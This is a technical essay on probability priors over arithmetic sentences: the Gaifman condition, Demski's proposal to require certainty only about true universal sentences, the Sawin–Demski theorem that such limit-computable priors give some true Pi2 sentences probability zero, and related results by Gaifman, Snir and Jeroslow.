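Only step 3 uses the Gaifman condition. Without it, a distribution could give positive probability to a false existential sentence by placing that probability on witnesses that no numeral names.

For example, suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. PA proves each of its instances, so every finite conjunction of them has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition the conjecture itself has probability 1. Likewise, if the twin prime conjecture is true, PA proves for each N that there is a twin pair above N, so the conjecture has probability 1. If it is false, then for some N there is no twin pair above N. That is a true universal sentence, so it has probability 1 for the same reason as Goldbach's conjecture. The twin prime conjecture contradicts it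 and so has probability 0.

Mercier and colleagues prove the same theorem by induction on the arithmetical hierarchy, but their version needs two corrections. Their second assumption gives P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) × P(ψ) for sentences that exclude each other, where additivity requires P(φ) + P(ψ). The product would give P(φ) × P(not φ) = 1 for every φ, so all sentences would have probability 1, including the false ones. Their induction also starts from Σ1 sentences, on the grounds that PA proves every true one. But PA does not refute the false Σ1 sentence "PA is inconsistent", for example, and the Gaifman condition is needed to force its probability to 0. Starting one level lower, as above, fixes this.

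The theorem implies that a prior satisfying the Gaifman condition assigns probability 1 to the set of true arithmetic sentences and probability 0 to every other completion of PA. A reasoner with such a prior would therefore know whether the twin prime conjecture is true without examining any primes.

Tarski's theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic can define such a distribution. If one did, another formula could express that a given sentence has probability 1, and that formula would define arithmetic truth. Every limit-computable function is definable in arithmetic, so no program's estimates can converge to such a distribution.

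Every limit-computable coherent distribution must therefore violate the Gaifman condition for some formula and give positive probability to omega-inconsistent completions. This holds even for a distribution concentrated on a single completion, such as T1 above, which is built by Lindenbaum's method and contains the true sentence that PA is consistent. If T1 were not omega-inconsistent, it would be the set of all true sentences, and no program could converge to it. Requiring only that true universal sentences get probability 1 is a weaker condition, but it has its own drawback.

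### Keeping the condition

Gaifman and Snir kept the condition even though they knew that, under it, no arithmetic formula can define a probability for all the sentences of their language. They call a distribution definable if an arithmetic formula defines its values on elementary sentences, which are combinations such as "E(3) and not E(7)". They justify this by proving that these values determine all the others. For a sequence of independent coin tosses with probability p of heads, a particular result with k heads and m tails has probability p^k × (1 − p)^m, which a program can compute if it can compute p. The distribution is then computable in their sense, although it also gives every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1.

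Mercier and colleagues object that this makes the arithmetic in the language pointless. Elementary sentences contain numerals but no other arithmetic, so a prior that is definable in this sense describes only beliefs about non-arithmetical facts. They conclude that Gaifman and Snir give up the rich language that Putnam asked for.

I would not go so far if the aim is to reason about coin tosses, because arithmetic is still useful there. We need it to state that "the tosses follow a computable pattern", and this sentence about E has a probability. Gaifman and Snir also prove that if the elementary values are computable, then the probabilities of all sentences with up to m alternating blocks of quantifiers are definable at level m + 1 of the hierarchy. For a claim such as "every toss lands heads", this means that the probability is limit computable, since it is a limit of values that a program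 can compute. Only the probabilities of all sentences together have no definition in the hierarchy. But the objection is decisive if we want probabilities for open mathematical problems, because Gaifman and Snir's distributions give those problems probability 0 or 1 from the start.

Gaifman and Snir also describe a trade-off in their framework between how dogmatic a prior is and how complex its definition is. They call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability 0 to consistent sentences, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0. For example, a prior that gives probability 1 to a coin being fair gives probability 0 to "every toss lands heads". A prior can give that one sentence positive probability and still be computable, as the first prior for E did. But Gaifman and Snir prove that giving positive probability to all the consistent sentences in wider and wider classes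 requires a more and more complex definition of the prior.

Hutter and colleagues resolve this trade-off by accepting a prior that no program can compute. In their logic, the counterpart of a world in which names suffice is a separating model, where any two functions that the language can describe, if they differ, differ on some argument that has a name. They list all the sentences that hold in at least one separating model, choose one such model for each sentence, and give the model for the ith sentence the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights add up to 1. Every sentence on the list has positive probability because its chosen model has positive weight, and the Gaifman condition holds because all the weight is on separating models. By the general rule above, instances can then confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model.

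Building this prior requires determining which sentences have a separating model, which no program can do. Hutter and colleagues call the reasoning agent they sketch "fictitious" for this reason, and they leave open how to approximate it. If the language contains addition and multiplication, the prior can be conditioned on the Peano axioms, which are finitely many sentences in higher-order logic. The conditioned prior is coherent and still satisfies the Gaifman condition, so it gives every arithmetic sentence its truth value. Hence no program can produce estimates that converge to the original prior on all sentences.

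### Convergence in almost every world

Gaifman and Snir's best-known argument for their framework is a theorem about learning. Suppose a reasoner learns the truth values of a sequence of test sentences, such as E(0), E(1), E(2), ..., and any two worlds differ on at least one of them. Then for any sentence ψ in the language, however complex, in almost every world the reasoner's probability for ψ tends to 1 if ψ is true there and to 0 if it is false. The worlds where this fails have total probability 0 under the reasoner's own prior.

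The proof uses the fact that a coherent reasoner's probabilities behave like prices in a fair game. Today's probability for ψ is the average of the probabilities they might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the probability kept rising from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and falling back again. A gambler could buy a one-dollar ticket on ψ at 40 cents or less, sell it at 60 cents or more, and repeat. Each round earns at least 20 cents, and the gambler can lose at most the 40 cents paid for the last ticket. Since a fair game has no expected profit, the expected number of such rises is at most 2. Endless swings therefore have probability 0, and the probability for ψ converges. It converges to the truth value of ψ because the test sentences together identify the world.

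The prior with the hidden exception is not covered by the theorem. Its test sentences cannot distinguish a world where everything is E from one where only an unnamed object is not E, so the probability can get stuck at 0.833.

The theorem also covers two reasoners whose priors give probability 0 to the same sets of worlds. With probability 1, the difference between their probabilities goes to 0 as the evidence grows, uniformly over all sentences. This holds even for questions that change with each observation, such as whether the next toss will land heads, where neither reasoner's probability has to converge.

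Gaifman and Snir call such results "inner answers" because the guarantee is relative to the prior and does not justify the choice of prior. They add that, without further assumptions, one can't estimate how long convergence will take.

A small example shows what "almost" leaves out. A reasoner sees a sequence of bits, numbered from 0, and has a prior with two equally weighted hypotheses:

- Even-numbered bits are all 0, and a fair coin decides the odd-numbered ones.
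- Odd-numbered bits are all 0, and a fair coin decides the even-numbered ones.

Now suppose that every bit is 0. The sentence "all even-numbered bits are 0" is true and starts with probability 1/2. The zero at position 0 is certain under one hypothesis and has probability 1/2 under the other, so the probability of the sentence rises to 2/3. The zero at position 1 brings it back to 1/2. Each later pair of zeros repeats the cycle, so the probability alternates between 1/2 and 2/3 forever.

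This does not contradict the theorem, because the prior gives the sequence of all zeros probability 0. The Gaifman condition also holds. If the reasoner looked only at the even-numbered bits, the probability that they are all 0 would be 1 / (1 + 2^-n), which tends to 1. The odd-numbered bits prevent convergence by supporting the rival hypothesis just as strongly. So a reasoner can fail to become convinced of a true universal sentence because they have seen other evidence besides its instances.

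The remedy is to give the sequence of all zeros positive weight. If it gets weight 0.01 and the two hypotheses split the rest equally, the probability of the sentence reaches about 0.956 after 20 zeros and tends to 1 as the zeros continue. In general, the exceptions have total probability 0, so a world with positive probability can't be one of them. But there are uncountably many sequences, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many.

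Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that the exceptions are a serious problem for the view that rational people reason this way. In one of his examples, a reasoner sees the binary digits of a number one by one and asks whether the number is rational, meaning that its digits eventually repeat. Every prior fails to converge to the truth for infinitely many sequences. Reasoners who are open-minded in a certain sense fail for typical sequences, yet all of them are certain in advance that they will succeed.

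"Typical" here has a topological meaning that can be defined by a game. Two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a finite string. A property is typical if the second player can guarantee that the finished sequence has it. Suppose that, after any finite string, some continuation would raise the reasoner's probability for "rational" above 2/3 and another would lower it below 1/3. On each turn the second player can add digits that push the probability above 2/3 and then below 1/3, so it never settles.

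A defender of the theorem can reply that topologically typical sequences are a poor guide to what to expect. The second player can also force the share of 1s above 0.9 and below 0.1 again and again, so a typical sequence violates the law of large numbers, yet few people would doubt that law for fair coins for that reason. Belot himself notes that topological and probabilistic notions of a negligible set can conflict. His objection is therefore strongest when nobody has good reason to trust a particular prior, because the certainty of success comes from the prior alone.

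The convergence theorem is trivial for pure arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture has the same truth value in all of Gaifman and Snir's worlds, so its probability is 0 or 1 before the first observation and never changes.

### Distributions that describe themselves

The Gaifman condition also conflicts with another property one might want, that a distribution be accurate about its own values. Adding a symbol Pr to the language of arithmetic makes it possible to write sentences of the form "Pr(φ) lies strictly between a and b" for fractions a and b. A distribution P is self-accurate if it assigns probability 1 to such a sentence whenever P(φ) does lie strictly between a and b.

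Coherent, self-accurate distributions exist. But they all give probability 0 to the completions that are true of the ordinary numbers when Pr stands for an actual assignment of probabilities to sentences. Call these the standard completions. The proof uses the diagonal lemma to build a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "Pr(G) is less than 1":

1. Suppose that P(G) is less than 1. By self-accuracy, "Pr(G) is less than 1" has probability 1. This sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore P(G) = 1.
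2. By self-accuracy again, each of the sentences "Pr(G) is greater than 1/2", "Pr(G) is greater than 2/3", "Pr(G) is greater than 3/4" and so on has probability 1.
3. By countable additivity, a random completion contains all of these sentences with probability 1. It also contains G, which puts Pr(G) below 1.
4. No actual number is less than 1 and also greater than 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and every later fraction in the list. So the random completion is standard with probability 0.

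A nonstandard model avoids the contradiction because Pr(G) can equal 1 − 1/c, where c is an infinite element. The completions that P allows can still contain every true sentence of pure arithmetic, and the only false sentences they contain involve Pr.

The Gaifman condition fails here in the same way as for the hidden exception. For every n, "Pr(G) is greater than 1 − 1/n" has probability 1. But if we add the axiom that any probability below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some n, which is true of real numbers, then "for all n, Pr(G) is greater than 1 − 1/n" has probability 0, because it contradicts G, which has probability 1.

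Step 3 of the proof requires countable additivity. With only finite additivity, one can define a measure on the standard completions alone that agrees with a coherent, self-accurate P on every sentence. Since P(G) = 1, the standard completions that contain G have total probability 1 under this measure. In each of them, Pr(G) falls short of 1 by some definite amount. But for any fixed fraction, the shortfall has probability 0 of exceeding it, just as the random exception to E had probability 0 of being any particular number.

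## Certainty about true universal sentences and its cost

Demski's prior draws sentences at random and discards contradictory ones, so it never assigns probability 1 to a true universal sentence that PA does not prove. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is such a sentence. Then "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" contradicts neither PA nor any verified case. If this sentence has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn first, the probability of Goldbach's conjecture can never exceed 0.999999, however many even numbers are checked.

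Demski did not think this was always a mistake. First-order logic permits omega-inconsistent theories, so a prior over first-order sentences can reasonably allow for them. But he thought a reasoner about the natural numbers should rule them out. The full Gaifman condition would do this, but no program can approach a prior that satisfies it. Demski wanted a prior that a program can approach and that leaves real uncertainty about undecidable sentences, so he proposed requiring the condition only for universal sentences.

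### Keeping the condition at one level

For a universal sentence "for all n, R(n)", PA proves every true instance and refutes every false one. The probability of "R(0) and … and R(n)" therefore stays at 1 if the universal sentence is true, and drops to 0 at the first counterexample if it is false. So the Gaifman condition for universal sentences is equivalent to Π1 certainty, which says that every true universal sentence has limiting probability 1.

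The full condition settles every arithmetic sentence because each application of it makes another possible. Demski's restriction ends this process after the true Σ2 sentences, each of which follows from a true Π1 sentence.

Π1 is the highest level at which a limit-computable prior could satisfy the condition. If the condition also held for Π2 sentences, then by the reasoning already given for the twin prime conjecture, every true Π2 sentence would have probability 1 and every false one probability 0. A program that converged to these probabilities would converge to the truth value of every Π2 sentence, which is impossible.

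### Confidence in axiom systems

Π1 certainty is attractive because it would let the reasoner learn in the limit whether a theory T is consistent, provided a program can list T's axioms. "T is consistent" is then a universal sentence, like "PA is consistent". If T is consistent, the reasoner's probability for this sentence tends to 1. If T is inconsistent, PA can verify the contradiction, and the probability tends to 0.

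The reasoner would therefore come to accept that PA is consistent, that PA plus that claim is consistent, and so on without end. By Gödel's second theorem, none of these theories can prove its own consistency. The theorem doesn't apply to the reasoner, because it concerns theories whose theorems a program can list. No program can list the sentences the reasoner ends up certain of, since that would yield a list of the true universal sentences, which no program can produce.

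Demski was thinking partly of artificial agents. An AI system with such a prior would eventually recognise that its starting axioms are consistent and could keep gaining logical strength in this way. He thought this might be a step towards an AI that can trust its own reasoning.

A reasoner can accept that a theory is consistent without accepting all its axioms. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory. The reasoner would become certain both that this theory is consistent and that its extra axiom is false.

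### Beliefs about its own probabilities

Demski found that a reasoner that comes to trust every consistent theory also learns something about itself. The reasoner is a program whose guesses approach certain values, and claims about what a program approaches in the limit are more complex than universal sentences. Π1 certainty still covers some of these claims because it also gives the true Σ2 sentences probability 1.

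Suppose the reasoner's probability for the twin prime conjecture converges to 0.37, and from stage 900 on all its guesses lie between 0.3 and 0.4. Consider these two sentences:

- At every stage from 900 on, the guess for the twin prime conjecture lies between 0.3 and 0.4.
- There is a stage from which on the guess for the twin prime conjecture always lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

The first is a universal sentence, because a program can check the guess at any given stage by running the reasoner's own program to that stage. It is true, so its probability tends to 1. The second follows from the first, so its probability also tends to 1. This holds as long as some stage is right, even if the reasoner doesn't know that it is 900.

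By the same argument, whenever a sentence's limiting probability lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the reasoner becomes certain that its guesses for that sentence eventually stay between a and b. This is close to the self-accuracy of the previous section, but here the reasoner's probabilities need no special symbol, because arithmetic can already describe the program that produces them.

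The implication runs in one direction only. The reasoner believes every true bound of this kind, but it may also believe false ones.

### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

Will Sawin, then at Princeton, found the drawback in July 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. He and Demski wrote a technical report on it that month, which MIRI released in December 2014.

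The abstract, which MIRI's *New report* reprints, assumes that an agent's probability for a true universal sentence tends to 1 as it sees more and more examples, and that its probabilities have "some plausible coherence properties". It concludes that some short true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. Demski's informal statement has more definite hypotheses and a stronger conclusion. If a program can approximate a coherent distribution that gives every true universal sentence probability 1, then that distribution gives some true Π2 sentences probability exactly 0.

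Both conclusions follow from three conditions on a program's guesses. The program's guess at stage n for the probability of φ is f(φ, n), a fraction from 0 to 1.

1. If PA proves that φ implies ψ, then f(φ, n) eventually exceeds f(ψ, n) by no more than any margin we choose, however small.
2. f(φ, n) + f(not φ, n) tends to 1.
3. If φ is a true universal sentence, f(φ, n) tends to 1.

Guesses that converge to a coherent distribution automatically satisfy conditions 1 and 2. The three conditions don't require the guesses to converge on every sentence, and whether they can is a separate question.

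A program can compute guesses that satisfy all three conditions. It keeps a list that alternates between theorems of PA, in the order it finds their proofs, and universal sentences. Whenever it finds a counterexample to a universal sentence, it strikes that sentence out. At each stage, it goes through the first n entries in order and accepts each one that is compatible, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with those it has already accepted. It then picks an assignment of truth values that makes every accepted entry true, and guesses 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones.

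A false universal sentence near the top of the list may distort these guesses for a very long time, but it has a counterexample and so eventually leaves the list. Only finitely many false sentences are above any given entry, and once they have all been removed, the program accepts the entry if it is true. So the program eventually accepts each theorem and each true universal sentence for good.

### From universal sentences to Π2 sentences

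If a Σ2 sentence "there is m such that for all n, R(m, n)" is true, then some number, say 28, makes "for all n, R(28, n)" true. By condition 3, the guesses of any program that satisfies the three conditions tend to 1 for this universal sentence. The universal sentence implies the Σ2 sentence, so by condition 1 the program's guesses for the Σ2 sentence also tend to 1.

If a Π2 sentence is false, its negation is equivalent to a true Σ2 sentence, so the guesses for the negation tend to 1. By condition 2, the guesses for the Π2 sentence then tend to 0.

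So the program gets every true Σ2 sentence and every false Π2 sentence right. The theorem is about true Π2 sentences and their negations, the false Σ2 sentences.

### A true sentence with probability 1/1000

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence θ that PA proves equivalent to

"for every N there is a stage n ≥ N with f(θ, n) < 1/1000".

θ is true if and only if the program's guess for θ falls below 1/1000 infinitely often. For this to be a Π2 sentence, the comparison with 1/1000 must be checkable. We can easily ensure this by letting a slow program repeat its last round of guesses while it works on the next one.

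If θ were false, its guesses would tend to 0, because θ is Π2. They would then be below 1/1000 from some stage on, and therefore infinitely often, which would make θ true. So θ is true, and its guesses fall below 1/1000 infinitely often. If they converge, the limit is at most 1/1000.

In fact the limit is exactly 1/1000. If the guesses for θ were below 1/1000 from some point on, this claim would be a true Σ2 sentence, so its guesses would tend to 1. But the claim implies θ, so the guesses for θ would also tend to 1, a contradiction. So the guesses for θ are also at least 1/1000 infinitely often. The all-or-nothing program described above, which only guesses 0 or 1, changes its guess for θ infinitely often.

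Replacing 1/1000 with any other fraction r between 0 and 1 gives a true Π2 sentence whose limiting probability, if it has one, is r. Since r can be as small as we like, for example 10^-100, this is the "arbitrarily low" probability of the abstract. Each sentence consists of a description of the program f, a description of the number r and a fixed amount of logical notation, so θ is short if f is a short program.

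### A true sentence with probability 0

Suppose that the program kept its guesses for every true Π2 sentence above some positive fraction, which could be different for each sentence. Then a Π2 sentence ψ would be true exactly when

"there are k and N such that f(ψ, n) ≥ 1/k for all n ≥ N",

because the guesses for a false one tend to 0. This condition on ψ is Σ2, so the true Π2 sentences would form a Σ2 set. But they don't, by Tarski's argument applied to Π2 sentences. There must therefore be a true Π2 sentence whose guesses come arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. If they converge, they converge to 0.

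A small change to θ produces an example, which this proof does not. Let Z be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "for every k ≥ 1 there is a stage n ≥ k with f(Z, n) < 1/k". If Z were false, the guesses for Z would tend to 0, which would make Z true. So Z is true, and the guesses for it come arbitrarily close to 0. The stronger conclusion therefore requires neither stronger hypotheses nor a longer sentence.

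The table shows the limiting probabilities of sentences on which the guesses converge.

| Class | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | 1 | 0 |
| Π1 | 1 | 0 |
| Σ2 | 1 | can be anything, and is 1 for "not Z" |
| Π2 | can be anything, and is 0 for Z | 0 |

The last row has the odd consequence that any Π2 sentence with a positive limiting probability, however small, is true. A limiting probability of 0.37 for the twin prime conjecture would imply that there are infinitely many twin primes, so it would not express moderate doubt.

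A limiting probability of 0 tells us very little in comparison, because the sentence might be false or might be like Z.

### What the reasoner believes about itself

The negation of Z is equivalent to "there is a k such that f(Z, n) ≥ 1/k at every stage n ≥ k". If the guesses for Z converge to 0, the reasoner becomes certain of "not Z", and so of the false claim that its guesses for Z stay above some positive fraction.

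The reasoner also believes every true bound on its own probabilities, so it becomes certain that its guesses for Z eventually stay below 1/2, below 1/3, below 1/4 and so on. It therefore believes that the limiting probability of Z is smaller than each fraction we can name, but not 0. Self-accurate distributions have the same omega-inconsistency about the sentence G, with 1 in place of 0.

A related problem is more serious for anyone who wants the reasoner to trust itself. Let S be the arithmetic sentence "the program f satisfies conditions 1 to 3". Arithmetic can express this because it can define truth for universal sentences. Assuming S, PA can carry out the proof that Z is true, so PA proves that S implies Z. By condition 1, the guesses for S eventually can't exceed those for Z by more than a tiny margin. Since the guesses for Z come arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, so do the guesses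 for S. If the guesses for S converge, the reasoner becomes certain that its own program lacks at least one of the three properties that make it reliable, although it has them all.

This also explains why the reasoner can't learn from its own limiting probabilities. If the twin prime conjecture had a limiting probability of 0.37, the reasoner would become certain that its guesses for the conjecture stay above 0.3. Someone who knew S could conclude from this that the conjecture is true, but the reasoner can't, because it does not believe S.

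Demski's claim that Π1 certainty brings a weak kind of self-trust is correct for particular bounds on particular probabilities. However, the reasoner would trust the consistency of every consistent axiom system but not its own guesses about universal sentences. This is much weaker self-trust than an AI designer would want.

### Whether Gaifman and Snir had already proved it

After the workshop, the participants discussed whether the result was a special case of a theorem Gaifman and Snir published in 1982. They thought it probably was not. Gaifman and Snir's distributions are certain of every arithmetic truth, whereas Sawin's result concerns distributions that a program can approximate.

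The theorem is about an empirical predicate E, for which Gaifman and Snir write a Π2 sentence τ. τ holds in a world exactly when E is true of the codes of the true arithmetic sentences and of nothing else. It lists the conditions that truth must satisfy. For example, E holds of the code of a negation exactly when E does not hold of the code of the negated sentence, and E holds of the code of "for all x, φ(x)" exactly when E holds of the code of every instance.

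τ is true in some world, since E can be any set of numbers. But every definable prior in Gaifman and Snir's sense gives τ probability 0. If τ had positive probability, then an arithmetic sentence ψ would be true exactly when "τ and E(code of ψ)" had positive probability. For a definable prior, arithmetic can express this condition, so arithmetic truth would be definable in arithmetic, contradicting Tarski's theorem.

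Both results use Tarski's method to find a Π2 sentence with probability 0, but otherwise they have little in common. The truth of τ is not a mathematical matter, because it depends on which numbers E happens to hold of. For Gaifman and Snir, no true sentence of pure arithmetic can have probability 0. The same τ has probability 0 under every definable prior, whereas Sawin and Demski's sentence Z depends on the program. No single true Π2 sentence could have probability 0 under all the programs in their theorem, because one can put any such sentence at the top of the all-or-nothing program's list, and the program will then accept it at every stage.

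Another theorem of Gaifman and Snir is closer in this respect. For any definable prior and any bound above 1/2, say 0.51, they construct a pattern, such as "E holds of 0, not of 1, not of 2, …". However long the observations have followed the pattern, the prior's probability that the next one will also follow it stays below the bound. The hypothesis that the pattern continues forever therefore has probability 0. Like Z, the pattern depends on the prior, and Gaifman and Snir credit Putnam with the idea of using a diagonal argument in this way. But unlike Z, which is a mathematical truth, the pattern is only a possible course of observations, so giving it probability 0 is hardly a fault in the prior.

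### How bad the error is

Demski called the failure rather severe. Probabilities in mathematics are meant to let a reasoner who can't settle a question still hold a reasonable degree of belief. A probability of 0 for a true sentence, which no evidence can raise, defeats that purpose.

On the other hand, he thought some of these errors are harmless. A sentence such as Z refers to the reasoner's own guesses, and every self-accurate distribution must make similar mistakes. Few mathematicians would care about them. He worried that there might be many others.

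There are infinitely many errors, and no computable list of true Π2 sentences contains them all. Suppose such a list did contain every true Π2 sentence whose guesses come arbitrarily close to 0. A Π2 sentence would then be true exactly when it is on the list or its guesses stay above some positive fraction. This is again a Σ2 condition, and no Σ2 condition can pick out the true Π2 sentences. So adding Z, or any computable list of true Π2 sentences, as axioms would leave other true sentences with guesses that come arbitrarily close to 0.

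The theorem guarantees errors about contrived sentences, but it doesn't tell us whether the reasoner would be wrong about any question that mathematicians have asked. If PA proves the twin prime conjecture, the guesses for it tend to 1, and if the conjecture is false, they tend to 0. The reasoner can wrongly reject the conjecture only if it is true and PA does not prove it, and whether the reasoner does so would depend on the details of the program.

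One response is to give up coherence for complicated sentences. The usual betting argument for coherence assumes that every bet is eventually settled. Suppose a reasoner sells a one-dollar ticket on the twin prime conjecture for 30 cents and another on its negation for 30 cents. Someone who buys both will make 40 cents if the question is settled, but lose 60 cents if it never is. So the reasoner isn't certain to lose money, and the argument doesn't show that the two probabilities must add up to 1. Demski suggested that intuitionistic probability, which allows the two to add up to less than 1, might preserve the advantages of Π1 certainty.

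Marcello Herreshoff, another workshop participant, proposed an extreme version that builds a random theory from universal sentences alone. PA refutes every false universal sentence, so the procedure never keeps one. The true ones are all compatible with one another, so the procedure keeps each one it draws. If the drawing goes on forever, the result is always PA plus all true universal sentences. This theory proves every true Σ2 sentence and nothing false.

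In this proposal, the probability of a sentence is the chance that the random theory proves it. A true Π2 sentence that the theory doesn't prove has probability 0, and so does its negation. The reasoner has no opinion about Z, whereas a coherent reasoner with Π1 certainty would reject it. But since only one theory can result, every probability is 0 or 1. No program can converge to these probabilities on every sentence, because they are 1 for true Σ2 sentences and 0 for false ones, and no program can decide all Σ2 sentences in the limit.

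Another way to avoid the errors is to have no beliefs about sentences above a certain level. Mercier and colleagues consider a restriction of this kind for Gaifman and Snir's priors, since arithmetic can define truth for any one level. They reject it as "draconian", because a computable prior could then cover only sentences whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds, which would exclude even Goldbach's conjecture.

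## Why a coherent limit must doubt some true universal sentences

If a program's guesses converge on every sentence to a coherent distribution, then for any positive number c, some true universal sentence has a limiting probability of at most c. Sawin and Demski's theorem is about programs whose guesses respect implication and negation in the limit and tend to 1 for every true universal sentence. Such guesses therefore can't converge on every sentence, unlike those in Lindenbaum's construction, though the theorem itself doesn't show this.

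Demski's informal version of the theorem is therefore vacuously true, because the distributions it describes don't exist. The version with three conditions is not vacuous, because some programs meet them, and those programs' guesses must keep changing forever on some sentences.

The argument, which is not Sawin and Demski's, uses only the diagonal lemma and the axioms of coherence, so a reader can check each step.

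### A program that settles only where nobody expects it

Suppose that the guesses f(φ, n) converge to P(φ) for every sentence φ, that P is coherent, and that c is 0.01. We construct a program g that runs forever and at every step displays one of the numbers from 1 to 201. For each number i, let Di be the sentence "there is a step N such that g displays i at every step from N on".

The program g has to calculate guesses about sentences that mention g. It can do this because the substitution trick behind the diagonal lemma also lets a program compute its own code, and g can then construct the sentences D1 to D201 from that code.

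At the start, g displays 1. In round n it calculates f(Di, n) for all 201 sentences, leaving the display unchanged while it works. If the guess for the sentence about the displayed number is below 0.01, g keeps that number. Otherwise it switches to the number whose sentence has the lowest guess. The rest follows in five steps:

1. PA proves that the display can't settle on two different numbers, so P(D1) + … + P(D201) is at most 1. At least one of these probabilities is at most 1/201, which is just under 0.005.
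2. The guesses converge, and there are only 201 sentences, so from some round on every guess lies within 0.001 of its limit. The lowest guess is then always below 0.006.
3. If g switches after that round, the guess for the new sentence is below 0.006. Its limit is therefore below 0.007 and its later guesses are below 0.008, so g never switches again. Hence g settles on some number j.
4. From then on the guess for Dj stays below 0.01, since otherwise g would switch to a number with a lower guess. So P(Dj) is at most 0.01.
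5. Let N be a step after the last switch. The sentence "from step N on, g always displays j" is true, and it is universal because a program can check any given step by running g that far. It implies Dj, so its probability is also at most 0.01.

For a different c, the same argument works with more than 1/c sentences and a threshold of c. For c = 0.01, 101 sentences are enough, and the other hundred only widen the margins. Two sentences and a threshold of 0.6 are enough to rule out Π1 certainty, because they produce a true universal sentence to which the limit assigns probability at most 0.6.

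Let U be the sentence in step 5. Its negation is the claim that g displays something other than j at some step from N on, and the reasoner gives this a probability of at least 0.99. So in the limit the reasoner is almost certain that the program that runs g and stops at the first such step will halt, although this program runs forever.

Observing g's output doesn't raise the probability of U either. PA proves by calculation that g displays j at step N, at step N + 1 and so on, so each of these instances already has probability 1 in the limit, and conditioning on them has no effect. The same holds for every later starting step, so there are infinitely many sentences like U.

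The argument shows how to write g but does not give N or j. To find U, we would have to know that g has made its last switch, and we have no way to tell.

### Jeroslow's theorem about theories

Robert Jeroslow proved a closely related result about theories in 1975. As Salehi and Seraji state it, if a consistent theory contains PA and its set of theorems is Δ2 (limit-computable), then the theory does not contain every true universal sentence.

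Jeroslow studied experimental logics, in which a reasoner may accept a justification for a formula and later withdraw it. A formula is recurring if the reasoner keeps returning to some justification for it, and stable if the reasoner eventually accepts one justification permanently. An experimental logic is convergent if every recurring formula is stable. Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* shows that the sets of theorems of convergent experimental logics are exactly the limit-computable sets, and proves Jeroslow's theorem using a self-referential sentence.

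To sketch the proof, suppose T is a consistent theory that contains PA and all true universal sentences. Suppose also that a program guesses whether each sentence belongs to T, and that its guesses for every sentence eventually settle on the right answer. Then T also contains all true Σ2 sentences. Let J be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "from some stage on, the program always guesses that J is not in T".

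- If J is not in T, the guesses settle on "not in T". J is then a true Σ2 sentence, so it is in T after all.
- If J is in T, the guesses settle on "in T". The claim that they do so is a true Σ2 sentence, so T contains it. But it implies "not J", so T is inconsistent.

Jeroslow's theorem gives a second proof that Π1 certainty is impossible for a coherent limit. Mercier and colleagues use the procedure described earlier, which builds a completion of PA from any coherent distribution. If the distribution is limit-computable, a machine with answers to halting questions can carry out the procedure, so the completion is also limit-computable. If every true universal sentence had probability 1, its negation would have probability 0 and the procedure would never choose it. The completion would then contain every true universal sentence, which Jeroslow's theorem rules out for a limit-computable completion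 of PA.

This proof is shorter but weaker. It shows only that some true universal sentence has a probability below 1, and that probability might be 0.999999, while the argument with g produces true universal sentences with probabilities as low as we like.

We already know that the Gaifman condition fails for every completion that Lindenbaum's method produces. Jeroslow's theorem adds that it fails at the lowest possible level, not only for sentences with many quantifiers. Each limit-computable completion denies some true universal sentence, and so asserts that some program halts when it does not. This applies even to T1, the completion chosen above to contain the true sentences C and C2. If we added any finite number of true universal sentences to its starting point, the resulting completion would still deny others.

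### Why the universal sentences alone are harmless

As noted earlier, a program can converge to the truth value of every universal sentence by guessing "true" until it finds a counterexample. This may seem to conflict with the results above. Why can't a prior adopt the program's guesses?

A program can converge to the truth about all universal sentences if it assigns probabilities only to those sentences. The difficulty comes from the Σ2 sentences that they imply. "From step 5,000 on, g always displays 3" implies "there is a step from which on g always displays 3", and so do the corresponding sentences about steps 5,001 and 5,002. A program can reject any one of these universal sentences when it finds a counterexample. To reject the Σ2 sentence, it would have to reject all of them, and there is always another one for which it has not yet found a counterexample.

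Godziszewski makes the same point about theories. The set of true universal sentences is limit-computable, but the set of sentences that follow from PA together with them is not. He also shows that adding only the universal sentences that PA leaves undecided gives the same result. These are all true, and PA already proves the other true ones.

He concludes that this explains why undecidable sentences are so hard for human minds, which he takes to be computers that learn by trial and error. The theorem does not quite support this, because it applies to all the undecidable universal sentences taken together. Adding any finite number of them to PA still gives a limit-computable theory. Most mathematicians accept one of them, "PA is consistent", without difficulty.

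### Guesses that never settle

The argument with g relies on only three properties of the guesses. The guesses for each sentence Di converge, the limits for mutually exclusive sentences add up to at most 1, and a sentence is never less probable in the limit than another that implies it. A reasoner that becomes certain of all true universal sentences in the limit must lack one of these properties or be uncomputable.

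The all-or-nothing program described above gives up convergence, but its guesses still tend to 1 for every true universal sentence and respect implication and negation in the limit.

A simpler version of g shows where such guesses fail to settle. It displays only 0 or 1 and switches whenever the guess for the current number's sentence reaches 0.99. Let D0 and D1 be the sentences for 0 and 1. If g settled on 0, then "from step N on, g always displays 0" would be a true universal sentence for some N. The guesses for that sentence would tend to 1, and so would those for D0, so g would switch, a contradiction. The same argument applies to 1. So g switches forever, and both D0 and D1 are false.

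Suppose the all-or-nothing program is running and g has displayed 0 since step 5,000. The sentence "from step 5,000 on, g always displays 0" has no counterexample yet. Once the program accepts both this sentence and the theorem that it implies D0, it has to make D0 true as well. The guess for D0 becomes 1, and g switches to 1, say at step 80,000. This is a counterexample to the universal sentence, so the program crosses that sentence out and can deny D0 again. Now "from step 80,000 on, g always displays 1" has no counterexample, and sooner or later the guess for D1 becomes 1. The cycle repeats without end.

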